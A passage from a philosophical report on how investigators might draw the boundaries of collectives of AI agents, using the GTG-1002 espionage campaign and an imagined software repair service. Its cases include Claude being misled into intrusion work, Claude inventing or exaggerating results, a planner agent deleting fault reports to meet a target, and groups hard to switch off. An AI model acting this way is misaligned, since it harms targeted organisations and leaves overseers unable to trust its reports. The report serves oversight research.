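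The human operators chose the targets, and a coordinating system divided the work into small tasks for instances of Claude. The operators returned at a few points to approve the next stage or decide which data to take. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

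Without the operators, the group would have had no reason to spy on these organisations in particular, though a measure of membership based on effort might exclude them. If an investigator froze the operators just after they had named a target, so that every request for approval succeeded, the software might still finish that intrusion, but it would not choose the next target. A candidate collective without the operators could therefore have, at most, the goal of completing one assignment.

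The model instances did not know the campaign's purpose, because each task looked legitimate on its own and the operators claimed to be doing defensive security testing. If every member of a collective had to know and accept its goal, the instances would not be members, even though they did most of the work. It is more useful to ask whether a component's responses serve the outcome, because an investigator who wants to stop the campaign needs to know about the instances regardless of what they were told.

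The 80–90% figure may also make Claude sound more self-sufficient than it was. Claude sometimes invented data or exaggerated what it had found, so its results needed careful checking. The estimates come from Anthropic, which could see only the use of its own model. Anthropic also found evidence that the operators passed their access to other teams. Those teams would be outside a boundary drawn around the first intrusion but might be inside one drawn around the whole espionage effort.

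### Can people and machines form one agent?

So far, this report has treated people and AI systems as possible members on the same terms. Some philosophers would object, because traditional theories of joint action require members to share intentions or make commitments to each other, which AI systems may be unable to do. The philosophy paper *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that people and AI systems can form a genuine collective agent without shared consciousness if they meet three conditions.

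- *Goal alignment* means that the components work towards a unified set of goals.
- *Functional complementarity* means that they contribute different abilities, and that together they can do what none could do alone. In medical diagnosis, for example, a doctor understands the patient's circumstances and an AI system finds patterns in a large number of scans.
- *Stable interactivity* means that the components keep adjusting to each other over time, including after errors. A radiologist learns when to trust the system's stated confidence, and the system changes in response to the radiologist's feedback.

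The paper distinguishes a goal-directed collective from trading programs that share information but have no common goal, and from a human body, whose cells aren't agents. In a hybrid collective, the people remain agents and keep control of the goals.

One objection is that almost anything useful would then count as a part. The paper replies that a component must be indispensable to how the whole processes information. Another objection is that an AI system can only be a tool because it has no experience of life and can't understand a person's values. The paper replies that acting together is different from understanding each other. Even people who act together keep separate points of view, so what matters is that the parties reliably respond to each other. The paper adds that critics overestimate how directly people understand one another. For example, a judge who decides whether a defendant's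 remorse is sincere also relies on inference and can be biased.

These replies are a persuasive defence of mixed groups in general, but the conditions help less with choosing members. Stable interactivity gives a sensible reason to exclude an owner who configured an agent once and left. Indispensability is too strict, because it would exclude all four of the repair service's interchangeable workers.

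Goal alignment is a more serious difficulty because the paper requires more than a common aim: the AI's objectives must also fit human core values, ethical norms and long-term human interests. GTG-1002 and its model instances were harming people, so they could not be a collective agent under this definition, and an investigator looking for dangerous collectives would rule them out. It would be better to require only that the components' responses serve a common outcome, good or bad.

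### Responsibility in mixed groups

Deciding who is a member doesn't settle who is to blame. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, an essay published by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Storrs-Fox considers organisations where AI systems take over some of the jobs of engineers, managers and inspectors. He accepts the common view that an organisation can itself deserve blame. When Britain's National Health Service gave patients infected blood, many people made mistakes, but each person's share of the blame may have been small compared with the harm.

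According to Storrs-Fox, an organisation can understand moral reasons because its human members can. Many philosophers think that present AI systems cannot. A group of humans and AI systems keeps this ability as long as it has human members, but he argues that it is culpable for a particular act only if people play an appropriate role in bringing it about. He leaves open exactly which roles are enough.

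Storrs-Fox argues that blaming a smaller group made up only of the human members often doesn't avoid the problem, because no such group exists. The left-handed employees of a company don't form an agent, because they have no goals or actions as a group apart from the rest of the company. Replacing all the right-handed employees with AI systems wouldn't make the left-handed ones an agent. The manager and reviewer of the repair service are in a similar position if they interact only through the software. The GTG-1002 operators may be different, since members of a state-sponsored team probably coordinate without the model's help.

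Suppose the planner starts deleting fault reports to meet the one-day target, and the deletions never reach the reviewer. She and the manager may both be members of the collective, but neither took part in the deletions, except that the manager set the target. On Storrs-Fox's account, the service as a whole might not be culpable. The manager could still be personally at fault for setting a target that could be met by deleting reports and not checking how the service met it. Storrs-Fox wants regulators and company leaders to make sure mixed groups have people in the right places. In the repair service, that could mean requiring the reviewer to approve any deletion beforehand.

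## Do copies of a model, shared memory and tools belong?

The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick that could count as part of the person using it or not, depending on the activity. Someone feeling their way across a dark room notices the walls through the stick, almost as if it were part of their hand, but if they drop it and look for it, it is just another object. As Abel and colleagues report, Anna Harutyunyan noted in a 2020 essay that one can plausibly draw the boundary around the person with or without the stick. The repair service's task board and test server could likewise count as part of the collective or not, depending on the activity. The service's four workers raise another problem, because they are copies of one model and may behave alike for that reason alone.

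### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argued that some things outside a person's body can be part of their mind. They start with the video game Tetris, in which players must judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. A player can rotate the shape in her head, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits, not only to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player whose brain implant rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's rotation seems to be part of her thinking, and the button does the same thing. The only obvious difference is that the button is outside her head, and whether that matters is the question.

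They conclude that a process outside the head counts as part of someone's thinking if it would clearly count when done inside the head, which is called the *parity principle*. A worker in the repair service has a similar choice to the Tetris player's, because it can either reason about what a patch will do or have the test server run it.

Clark and Chalmers make a similar argument about memory. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries, and he looks up the address before walking there. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. If Otto had a physically identical twin who had written "51st Street" by mistake, the twin would walk to the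 wrong street. Clark and Chalmers think that treating the notebook as something Otto merely consults makes every explanation of his behaviour needlessly complicated.

Four features make Otto's case clear. He rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it, he can find the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and it is there because he once accepted it as true. Clark and Chalmers aren't sure that the last feature is necessary. Cases that lack some of these features are less clear. They think the Internet probably isn't part of most people's minds, but that certain files on someone's computer might be. Another person could also be part of someone's mind. Their example is the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife to recognise people.

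The task board has the first three features if the workers read it before every job and take its entries as correct. It has the fourth only in part. The planner writes the tasks, but a customer may have written the text of a fault report and could have hidden an instruction in it. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, and they leave the question open. If outsiders can write on the board, it is part of the group's memory, but they can also use it to change what the group does.

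### Does close interaction make something a part?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of a *coupling-constitution fallacy*, inferring that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. They illustrate it with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The nerves that make a muscle contract interact closely with it but are not part of it. If reliable access, frequent use and trust were enough, they say, a rock that someone always carried, used and trusted would be part of that person's memory.

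They think we first need to know what makes a process thinking. Part of their answer is that thoughts have a meaning of their own, whereas a stop sign or a word in a notebook has a meaning only because people agreed on one. They add that brains process information differently from devices such as phones and cameras, since a brain can use language and recognise faces in varied conditions and those devices can't. That evidence is out of date because computers can now do both, although they may use different processes.

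Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, finds both sides' rules unsatisfactory. There is no agreed account of which things have a meaning of their own, as Adams and Aizawa have admitted. The parity principle requires a judgement about how similar two processes must be, and there is no agreed standard for that either. Otto's notebook and Inga's memory do the same job when described roughly, but they work differently in detail. Each side therefore relies on an assumption that the other can reject.

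Someone investigating the repair service would rather decide whether the task board belongs with the workers without first deciding whether a language model's states have a meaning of their own. The warning about the fallacy still applies, because it doesn't depend on whether anything in the service thinks. The workers use the test server constantly, but this alone doesn't make it a member of a collective with a goal.

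Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, considers agency instead of thought. She argues that a person together with a tool, or a group of people, can meet the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed. She attributes this to their living members and does not consider systems without people. Her argument could support treating a manager and the software he uses as an agent, but it doesn't support treating the workers and their board as one without him.

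Another worry is that nothing limits how far the unit extends. The workers depend on the test server, the server depends on a network, and the network depends on a power station. Philosophers call this *cognitive bloat* when the unit is a mind. Removing components one at a time and checking the backlog score exposes some idle members, but it makes this problem worse. The score would fall to zero without electricity, so the power station would count as a member. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* requires each part to be indispensable, but that also makes it hard to exclude the power station, because one would have to explain why supplying power does not contribute to how the service processes information.

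### Changing the part and changing the whole

Kaplan proposes a test that doesn't require a definition of thinking. He treats the question as one that scientists in every field face when they separate the parts of a mechanism from the conditions it needs. In one of his examples, geckos climb walls because forces between molecules hold the tiny hairs on their feet to the surface. When experimenters changed the surface to strengthen these forces, the geckos gripped harder in proportion. The wall clearly affects the grip, but that doesn't show whether it is part of the gecko's climbing mechanism.

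The philosopher Carl Craver published the test, known as *mutual manipulability*, in 2007. Krickel sets out its conditions in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*. What the component does must happen within what the whole does. Changing what the component does must also change what the whole does, and vice versa. The changes must be clean, so someone who alters a component must not also affect the whole by another route.

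For example, researchers think that a mouse searching for a platform hidden under cloudy water uses a map built by its hippocampus, a part of the brain. If this is right, damaging the hippocampus should make the mouse worse at finding the platform, and setting the mouse to search should change the activity in its hippocampus. The mouse's stomach may also be digesting food during the search, but being inside the mouse is not enough to make it part of how the mouse searches.

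Kaplan's main example is an experiment in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks and kept looking back at it instead of memorising the whole pattern. Giving people this task changed their eye movements, and making them keep their eyes on one spot made them take much longer. Kaplan concludes that the eye movements are part of the remembering. Gravity fails the test because, although changing it would affect the brain and so the copying, nothing people do while copying changes gravity. It is a background condition, even though no one could do the task without it.

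Investigators could apply the test to the repair service by interfering with one component at a time and then giving the whole service more work. The table shows the results we would expect, not experimental data.

| Component | Interfere with the component | Add fifty fault reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task board | Delete half the tasks, and the workers leave those faults alone | The planner posts more tasks | Pass |
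| Test server | Make it fail every patch, and the workers rewrite good patches | The server runs more tests | Pass |
| Electricity supply, measured by its voltage | Cut it, and all work stops | The voltage stays the same | Fail |
| Electricity supply, measured by the power it delivers | Limit it, and the machines slow down | The machines draw more power | Pass |

The electricity supply passes or fails depending on how we describe it. Described by its voltage, it resembles gravity, but its output rises slightly when the service works harder. We can exclude it under either description by asking whether different settings of a component lead the group to do different things. If the test server reports a different error, the workers write a different patch. The power supply affects whether and how fast they work, but not which patch they write.

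Philosophers have suggested a similar condition for the extended mind, but Krickel thinks it won't help much with what she calls the challenge of trivial extendedness. A mouse can't get out of a maze without moving its legs, and its leg movements pass Craver's test, but nobody would conclude that some of its memory is in its legs. The extra condition wouldn't exclude the leg movements, since different movements take the mouse to different places. Krickel instead proposes that the parts of a cognitive process must not be specific to one behaviour. This problem is less serious for goal-directed collectives, where the question is which components bring about the outcome, not which ones do the thinking. The legs are part of the animal that gets out of the maze, even if none of its memory is in them.

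The test also handles the four interchangeable workers better than the backlog trials do, because removing one of them may change how long the repairs take even if the backlog score stays the same. Kaplan's copying experiment used this kind of evidence. People who were not allowed to move their eyes finished the task, but more slowly.

### Problems with the test

It isn't clear that anyone can change a whole separately from its parts. A clean change to the repair service would have to alter what the service does first and affect the task board only as a result. But the service does nothing apart from what its components do. If the investigators add fifty fault reports by writing them on the board, they have changed the board directly. If they send the reports to the planner instead, they have changed another component, which then changes the board. Several philosophers have objected that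 Craver's conditions don't fit together for this or related reasons, although Krickel thinks this kind of problem has a solution.

*From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* interprets the test differently, as looking for components that continually affect each other. The investigators could then check whether the server's results change the workers' patches and whether the new patches change the server's next results. This seems easier to do, but it loses one attraction of Craver's version. Craver held that a component can't both cause what the whole does and be part of it, so applying his test didn't mean inferring membership from cause and effect. If continual cause and effect can make something a part, defenders of the test have to explain why Adams and Aizawa's objection doesn't apply.

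The objection would be strong in the repair service, because customers and the service also affect each other. When customers report more faults, the workers write more patches, and bad patches lead customers to report more faults. Two chess players also respond to each other throughout a game, but they are opponents with conflicting goals.

Craver's version could exclude the customers because it requires a component's activity to happen within the activity of the whole. But to check this, the investigators would need to know where the service's activity ends, which is what they were using the test to find out. Krickel explains the requirement in terms of regions of space and time, which works for a mouse because its skin marks a boundary. The repair service may run on machines in several countries that also do unrelated work, so its location doesn't give it an obvious boundary.

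We can better exclude the customers by using the condition we used for people, that a component's responses must help bring about the outcome. If the goal is to keep the backlog small, customers who report more faults after bad patches don't meet this condition, because their reports make the backlog larger. The test server meets it because its error messages help the workers repair faults. To apply this condition, we must choose a goal before deciding who is in the group, and another goal could give another group. Kaplan's task is easier because he can begin with activities that everyone agrees involve thinking, such as solving a maths problem, but there is no similar list of activities that everyone agrees a group of AI systems carries out as one.

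### Copies of one model

The workers' shared weights fail Craver's test during a typical trial. Changing the weights would change how all four workers behave, but nothing the workers do in a day changes the weights. The weights are therefore a background condition, like gravity in the copying experiment. If the company retrained the model each month on records of the workers' repairs, the group's work would change the weights, and over a year there would be a good case for counting them as part of the collective.

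The shared weights can make the workers act alike even if none of them knows that the others exist. Suppose each of the four workers mistakenly closes a genuine fault report as a duplicate on 5% of nights. If the mistakes were unrelated, all four workers would make them on the same night about once in 160,000 nights, so an investigator who saw this happen might reasonably suspect coordination. But if a particular wording always leads the model to make this mistake, and that wording appears in all four workers' reports on the same 5% of nights, they will all make the mistake together about once in 20 nights. Shared instructions, such as Moltbook's file of suggestions, can have the same effect.

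Investigators can separate the effects of a common origin from those of communication by comparing workers' decisions on the same kind of input. Suppose that half of all fault reports are vague, and a model closes 90% of vague reports and 10% of clear ones. If two workers run copies of this model and both receive every report, they will make the same decision 82% of the time without communicating. Two workers who each closed a random half of the reports would agree only 50% of the time. The extra agreement comes from the reports and the shared weights. Among the vague reports, the second worker closes 90% whether or not the first one did, so their agreement is not evidence of communication.

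A stronger check is to interfere with one worker. If the investigators make the first worker close every vague report and the second still closes 90% of them, the first worker's decisions aren't affecting the second's. If the second starts closing nearly all of them, the two are probably connected, perhaps through the task board. The investigators can also replace one worker with a different model of similar ability. If the group still divides up the work and recovers from setbacks, the planner and the board hold it together, not the shared weights.

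Copies of a model might form a collective without exchanging messages if they know they are copies. In the game that Jørgensen and colleagues describe, two players do best if both choose 1 but can get stuck with both choosing 0. Two players that know they are copies might each reason that the other will choose the same number, so both would choose 1, as a single agent would. Forcing one copy to choose 0 wouldn't reveal this, because the other's choice wouldn't change. Investigators could instead tell each copy that its partner is an unfamiliar model. If the copies then stopped choosing 1, they had been relying on the belief that they were copies. Shared weights can therefore help form a collective, but here only because the copies know they share them and use that knowledge.

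### How many workers are there?

So far we have counted the workers by instance, but *How to Count AIs* raises other options. Counting by shared goal doesn't help draw a boundary, because investigators are trying to find out which components share a goal. Conversations are another possible unit. Suppose the company starts a new conversation for each of the day's fifty repairs.

| What counts as one worker | Workers in a day | Suitable for |
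|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | 1 | Correcting a habit that every copy has |
| A worker instance that takes tasks from the board | 4 | Working out how the group divides up its work |
| A conversation | 50 | Tracing which information led to which action |

How we count members changes the number of candidate collectives. If we count the workers as one member instead of four, the number of possible groups falls from 502 to 57. If we count each conversation as a member, it rises to about 36 quadrillion, and an investigator who searches through them is far more likely to find a group that passes the test only by luck.

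The hardware doesn't determine which count is right. One copy of the weights in a computer's memory can often serve many conversations at once, and successive messages in a conversation may go to different computers. All four workers could therefore run on one copy, or one worker's repair could involve several copies.

Counting by conversation also has difficult cases. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software may replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary. It may also copy a conversation halfway through so that the model can try two repairs at the same time. The two copies have the same past, but each soon contains information the other lacks. To trace who knew what, it makes sense to count them as two from the moment they split.

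Memory that lasts longer than a conversation can make several conversations look like one worker. Suppose each worker keeps its own file of notes, reads it at the start of every repair and relies on it. The file then does for the worker what the notebook does for Otto, and Clark and Chalmers say Otto is best understood as a system that includes his notebook. By the same reasoning, the worker would be the series of conversations together with the file. If all four workers read and wrote to a single file, this reasoning would no longer separate them, although they could be working on four different repairs at once.

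## Can the boundary be found before any goal is ascribed?

Craver's mutual manipulability test requires an investigator to name something the whole group does, and for the repair service that meant choosing a goal first. A structural rule would avoid this by drawing the boundary from facts about control, messages, memory, upkeep or organisation, which someone could collect without any view of the group's goal. Fixing the boundary first would make it harder for an interested party to pick one that gives the verdict they want.

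### Absolute control

Reinforcement learning usually sets the boundary between an agent and its environment by what the agent controls. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. They explain in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that the boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. For example, someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

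The rule usually places the boundary inside the body. A robot's motors, joints and sensors belong to the environment, because the learning program can command a movement but can't guarantee it. A person's muscles and skeleton also belong to the environment. The reward is outside the agent too, even if the machine computes it internally, because it defines the task, and an agent that could set it at will would have no task.

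To apply the rule to the repair service, an investigator would list what each participant can set to any value. The planner can choose the wording of its tasks, but not the patches, since a worker may misread a task, fail at it or decline it. It also can't choose the test results or the reviewer's decisions. The rule therefore puts the planner and every other participant in separate boundaries. Even the manager controls only the target. The task board falls outside every boundary because the planner and the workers both write on it.

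Absolute control has no obvious meaning for a group whose members can refuse. If it means that one member controls all the others absolutely, no group with a person in it would qualify, and neither would most groups of language models. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, told Claude that they were doing defensive testing, which would have been pointless if they could have set its behaviour at will. If it means that the members together control what they jointly do, every group qualifies. Even twenty unrelated trading programs can together produce any pattern of buying and selling, because each one controls its own orders.

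An investigator could relax "arbitrarily" to "usually". Suppose each of four workers does what the planner asks 95% of the time, and their failures are independent. All four then comply 81% of the time, but twenty equally obedient workers would all comply only 36% of the time. A cut-off of 80% would therefore accept the small team and reject the large one, although no member of the large team is any harder to control. Somebody would also still have to choose the cut-off.

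The rule also depends on goals. Sutton and Barto say that in practice the boundary follows from a choice of states, actions and rewards, and in their framework the reward defines the goal. A complicated robot may contain several agents, each with its own boundary, and one may make high-level decisions that another has to carry out. In an exercise, they ask whether a driver's actions are movements of the steering wheel and pedals, the turning force of the tyres, the twitches of the driver's muscles or the choice of destination. They also ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether it is a free choice. Someone designing a program for a known task can choose freely, but an investigator who arrives after an incident doesn't know the task.

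Researchers can also measure control instead of judging it. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses *empowerment*, which is how much information a system's choices carry about what happens outside it. A system that can reliably bring about either of two outcomes has 1 bit of empowerment, and a system with only one option has 0. Tsiokos tested this in a small simulated world where an outside schedule dictated the action. An analyst who mistook the schedule for the system's own choice would measure 1 bit, when the right answer was 0. An analyst could make the same mistake with the repair service if a timer outside it decided when the planner posted tasks. The calculation is exact, but the analyst must first decide what is outside the system.

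### Who talks to whom

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon suggested charting who talks to whom and treating the dense clusters as the groups.

Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* when the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. His example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room reach nearly the same temperature within a few hours, while the rooms take days to even out with each other. For the first few hours, one can predict the temperatures in a room while ignoring the other rooms. After that, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the whole building. Simon thought departmental boundaries in a company work much like the walls.

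The table gives invented message counts for one day at the repair service, 402 messages in all.

| Link | Messages |
|---|---|
| Planner and task board | 60 |
| Each worker and the test server | 40 |
| Each worker and the task board | 30 |
| Each worker and the reviewer | 15 |
| Manager and planner | 2 |

Simon's definition needs a cut-off, which he calls epsilon, below which an interaction counts as weak. If the investigator ignores links of 10 messages or fewer, the manager drops out and the other eight components form one group. If the cut-off is 20, the reviewer drops out as well. If it is 35, the rest split in two, with the planner and the board in one group and the workers and the server in the other.

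Simon shows that the same happens in chemistry, where a cut-off just below the strength of the strongest bonds divides matter into molecules. But the bonds inside a water molecule are roughly ten times as strong as those between neighbouring molecules, so a wide range of cut-offs gives the same answer. In the repair service's counts, the largest gap, measured as a ratio, lies between 2 and 15, and a cut-off there excludes the manager. That result is questionable, since his two messages might change what everyone else does all day. *Simon on complexity* (2013), an essay on his work, notes a related weakness. Near-decomposability depends on being able to separate the influences of connected subsystems, which is hard where small causes can have disproportionate effects.

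Shared tools can also make separate groups look like one. In Simon's account of the economy, most industries deal mainly with a few others, but he made an exception for consumption because nearly all industries have strong links to consumers. The task board plays a similar role in the repair service. If the whole company used one board, the repair workers and the sales team would both have dense links to it, and the chart could show them as one cluster. The investigator could leave the board off the chart, but that would leave out the group's memory.

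People may also form clearer clusters than AI systems do. Simon thought social groups are limited in size partly because a person can carry on only one conversation at a time. One copy of a model can carry on many at once, so a planner could stay in close contact with hundreds of workers in a dozen teams. Some components also serve several systems without belonging wholly to any. *Complex systems* (2011) gives the example of business lobby groups, which influence both governments and firms but aren't a subsystem of the state. Similarly, a reviewer who checks patches for three services wouldn't belong wholly to any of them.

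### Scoring a division

Network researchers often score a whole division into groups, so that they don't have to choose a cut-off. Their most popular score is *modularity*:

Q = Σ [L_c/L − (d_c/2L)²]

The sign Σ means that we add up the bracket for every group c in the division. L is the total number of messages, and L_c is the number that stay inside group c. d_c is the total of the messages that each member of c sends or receives, so a message between two members counts twice and a message to or from an outsider counts once. Every message has two ends, so there are 2L ends, and d_c/2L is the group's share of them. If the ends were paired at random, about (d_c/2L)² of all messages would fall inside the group. The bracket is therefore the share of messages that are inside the group minus the share expected by chance.

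Suppose two teams have three agents each. Each pair of teammates exchanges 10 messages, and the teams exchange 4 messages between them. Each team has three pairs, so L_c = 30 and L = 30 + 30 + 4 = 64. Each team has 60 + 4 = 64 of the 128 message ends, so its bracket is 30/64 − (64/128)² = 0.21875, and the two brackets add up to Q = 0.4375. If we treat all six agents as one group, every message and every end is inside it, so Q = 1 − 1 = 0. If the teams exchange 30 messages instead of 4, L rises to 90, each bracket falls to 30/90 − 1/4, and Q falls to about 0.17. Two teams still describe the agents better than one group does, but by a smaller margin.

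The best division of the repair service scores 0.124. It puts the manager, planner and board in one group and the workers, server and reviewer in the other. Moving one worker to the planner's group lowers the score only to 0.123, although all four workers do the same job. All nine components together score 0, as does any group that contains everything in the records, so an investigator who collects only the service's own messages can never get a positive score for the service as a whole.

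Whether modularity puts two groups together can also depend on messages that neither group sends or receives. Merging two groups raises modularity if they exchange more messages than expected by chance. The expected number is the product of the two groups' message ends divided by 2L, where L is the total number of messages. For the two teams of three, it is 64 × 64/128 = 32. They exchange only 4, so they stay apart. Now suppose we include the company's other departments, which send messages among themselves but none to either team. This increases L and so lowers the expected number. Once the other departments send more than 448 messages, L exceeds 512, the expected number falls below 4, and merging the teams raises modularity. In the repair service, 168 messages elsewhere in the company are enough to join the two halves.

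Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, showed that this is a general weakness. Modularity can miss even an unmistakable group if it is below a certain size, which depends on the total number of links in the network. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) gives the example of a network of cliques, groups in which everyone has a link to everyone else, with a single link between neighbouring cliques. If there are enough cliques, merging cliques gives the highest modularity.

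A single message can also change the result, as *Community detection in graphs* (2009) warns. If the company in the example sends 500 messages in all, the two teams are separate, but one more message between them would merge them.

Some versions of modularity have a parameter that makes the groups larger or smaller. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found that adjusting it doesn't solve the problem. Settings that favour large groups merge small ones, settings that favour small groups split large ones, and in networks whose groups vary widely in size no setting avoids both errors. *Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting* (2009) reports more promising results for methods that give links different weights. An investigator could give a message about a change of target more weight than one about a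 test result, but choosing the weights would require a judgement about what the messages are for.

### How the past predicts the future

Messages show contact at one time, but a group should also persist. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) treats an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its own past into its future. The better its past predicts its future, the more of an individual it is.

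This can reveal a group that no single part would suggest. Suppose two workers each hold a note that reads 0 or 1, set by a separate coin toss, and they swap notes every night. We can't predict either worker's note tomorrow from the note it holds today, but the two notes together determine both of tomorrow's notes. Each worker alone therefore scores 0 bits, while the pair scores 2.

Adding unrelated parts inflates the score. Suppose a file holds a third random bit and never changes. Its current state perfectly predicts its next state, so adding it to the pair raises the score from 2 bits to 3. We can correct for this by subtracting what each part's current state predicts about its own next state. The corrected score is 2 bits with or without the file.

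The correction doesn't remove patterns that come from outside. If customers report most faults on Mondays, the service's backlog in one week will be a good predictor of its backlog in the next, even though the customers cause the pattern. We could subtract whatever can be predicted from the surroundings, but then we would have to say what the surroundings are.

For the repair service, the answer depends on how far ahead we predict. Suppose the company ends every model conversation at midnight, the board lists all unfinished work, and the manager adjusts the target each morning after looking at the backlog. From one day to the next, only the board and the manager carry over much relevant information, and we can predict tomorrow's backlog and target better from both together than from either alone. The planner and the workers start afresh each day. Their weights carry over but add no information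 because they never vary. Over a day, the individual is therefore the manager and the board, which can't repair anything on their own. If we predict only a few minutes ahead, the individual also includes the planner and the workers, because their conversations contain a lot of information about what they will do next.

Exact copies are a further difficulty. They have the same content, so the content can't show whether they are two individuals or one. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) starts from this problem and proposes changing one copy and measuring how much the other is affected. An investigator could similarly interfere with one worker to see whether another responds. The paper studies patterns in cellular automata, which are simulated grids whose cells change by simple rules, and not AI services. It also grades each split between individuals by how far one adjustable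 setting can change before the split disappears.

We could try the same with Simon's cut-off. In the repair service, cut-offs from 2 to 14 give the group of eight, and cut-offs from 15 to 29 give the group of seven. Which group is sturdier depends on whether we compare differences or ratios. The group of seven covers more values, 15 against 13, but the highest cut-off for the group of eight is seven times the lowest, against about twice for the group of seven.

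Another statistical approach is to look for a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside doesn't help us predict the inside. If the components affect each other only through messages, the components in direct contact with a group form a blanket around it. The blanket around a single worker is the board, the server and the reviewer, and the blanket around the planner is the manager and the board. The blanket around the group of all nine is the customers and the rest of the company. All 502 candidate groups therefore have a blanket, many of them nested, which is why Hallgren could find such boundaries at every scale from the cell to the organism. A blanket helps us describe a group once we have picked it, but it doesn't help us decide which group to pick.

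### Keeping itself going

Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, and Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, applies their requirement to groups. An investigator would list the processes in a candidate group and ask what sustains each one. If process A sustains B, B sustains C and C sustains A, the group has *operational closure*. It is also *precarious* if each process would stop or run down without the others. A crystal isn't precarious, because it keeps its shape without doing anything once it has formed.

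A group doesn't include things it needs but doesn't sustain. A plant depends on the sun, but the sun doesn't depend on the plant. Lewis-Martin says a business similarly needs its customers, but they are not part of it.

In one of his cases, John and Jane agree to paint their house together. If John hurts his back, Jane can carry on, so the two are not an individual. If they start a painting company in which John finds the jobs and Jane does the painting, each role depends on the other, and the company may be an individual. A human chain formed to reach a drowning swimmer also counts as an individual, even though it breaks up minutes later, because it fails if someone in the middle lets go. Machines can be parts too, since the rule doesn't depend on what the parts are made of.

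The planner, workers, board and server don't sustain each other in this way. If the workers stopped, the planner would go on posting tasks, and if the planner stopped, the workers would run out of work but stay ready for more. They all depend on the company to pay for their computers. The company can pay because customers stay, and customers stay partly because the service repairs their programs. The parts sustain each other only if the finance department is included, so the rule picks out the company and not the service. The customers are arguably part of this loop too. A plant does nothing for the sun, but the service helps keep its customers, so it is less clear why the boundary should exclude them.

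AI groups will often fail this test because outsiders keep them running. The instances of Claude in the espionage campaign did nothing to pay for or restart themselves, so the software alone was not an individual. A larger group might have been one if a sponsor kept funding the operators because of the stolen data, but investigators would need to know about the sponsor's budget decisions to check this.

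Tomczyk argues that an artificial system has no boundary of its own, because its designer decided where it ends. To be autonomous, it would need considerable freedom to produce and maintain itself. Barandiaran and colleagues count a kitten kept warm by its mother as passive. Tomczyk reports an objection by Fred Cummins that an observer could treat mother and kitten as one system, and then the movement starts inside that system. Tomczyk accepts that observers with different aims can draw such boundaries differently, so self-maintenance doesn't remove the observer's choice.

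The choice can also enter through the processes an analyst starts from. Lewis-Martin calls a university an individual because its teaching, research, administration and enrolment depend on each other, and he starts from teaching and research as its most obvious processes. Someone who thought of the university mainly as a landlord would start from different ones.

The rule is useful because it identifies groups of agents that people couldn't stop just by no longer maintaining them, such as a group that earned money, rented its own servers and restarted its crashed members. But a group that is hard to switch off need not have a goal, and one that depends entirely on a careless owner can still do harm within hours.

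### Forming a joint view

The political theorists Christian List and Philip Pettit look for organisation instead. On their account, a group is an agent if it has a shared way of forming joint beliefs and aims, correcting them when they conflict, and acting on them. Voting alone is not enough, because it can produce joint beliefs that contradict each other. Suppose a committee of three releases a patch only if it repairs the fault and is safe. Two members may believe it repairs the fault and two may believe it is safe, but if only one believes both, the majority will vote against release.

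| | Does it repair the fault? | Is it safe? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each member's view is consistent. The committee holds that the patch works and is safe, yet refuses to release it. To act coherently, it needs another procedure, such as voting only on whether the patch works and whether it is safe, and letting those answers settle whether to release it. It would then release a patch that two of its three members would have held back, so the decision would be attributable to the committee in a way that it isn't to most of its members.

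To apply the account, an investigator looks for such a procedure and counts those who take part in it. Suppose a worker marks a fault as repaired, the test server reports a failure, and the planner reopens the task. The service has corrected its own record. The planner, the workers and the reviewer all contribute judgements, and so does the manager if he revises the target in response to their reports. The board and the server are harder to place, since they may be tools the group uses to keep records and run tests rather than members. AI members are not an obstacle in principle. *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (List 2021) treats groups and AI systems as two kinds of non-human agent that can pursue goals.

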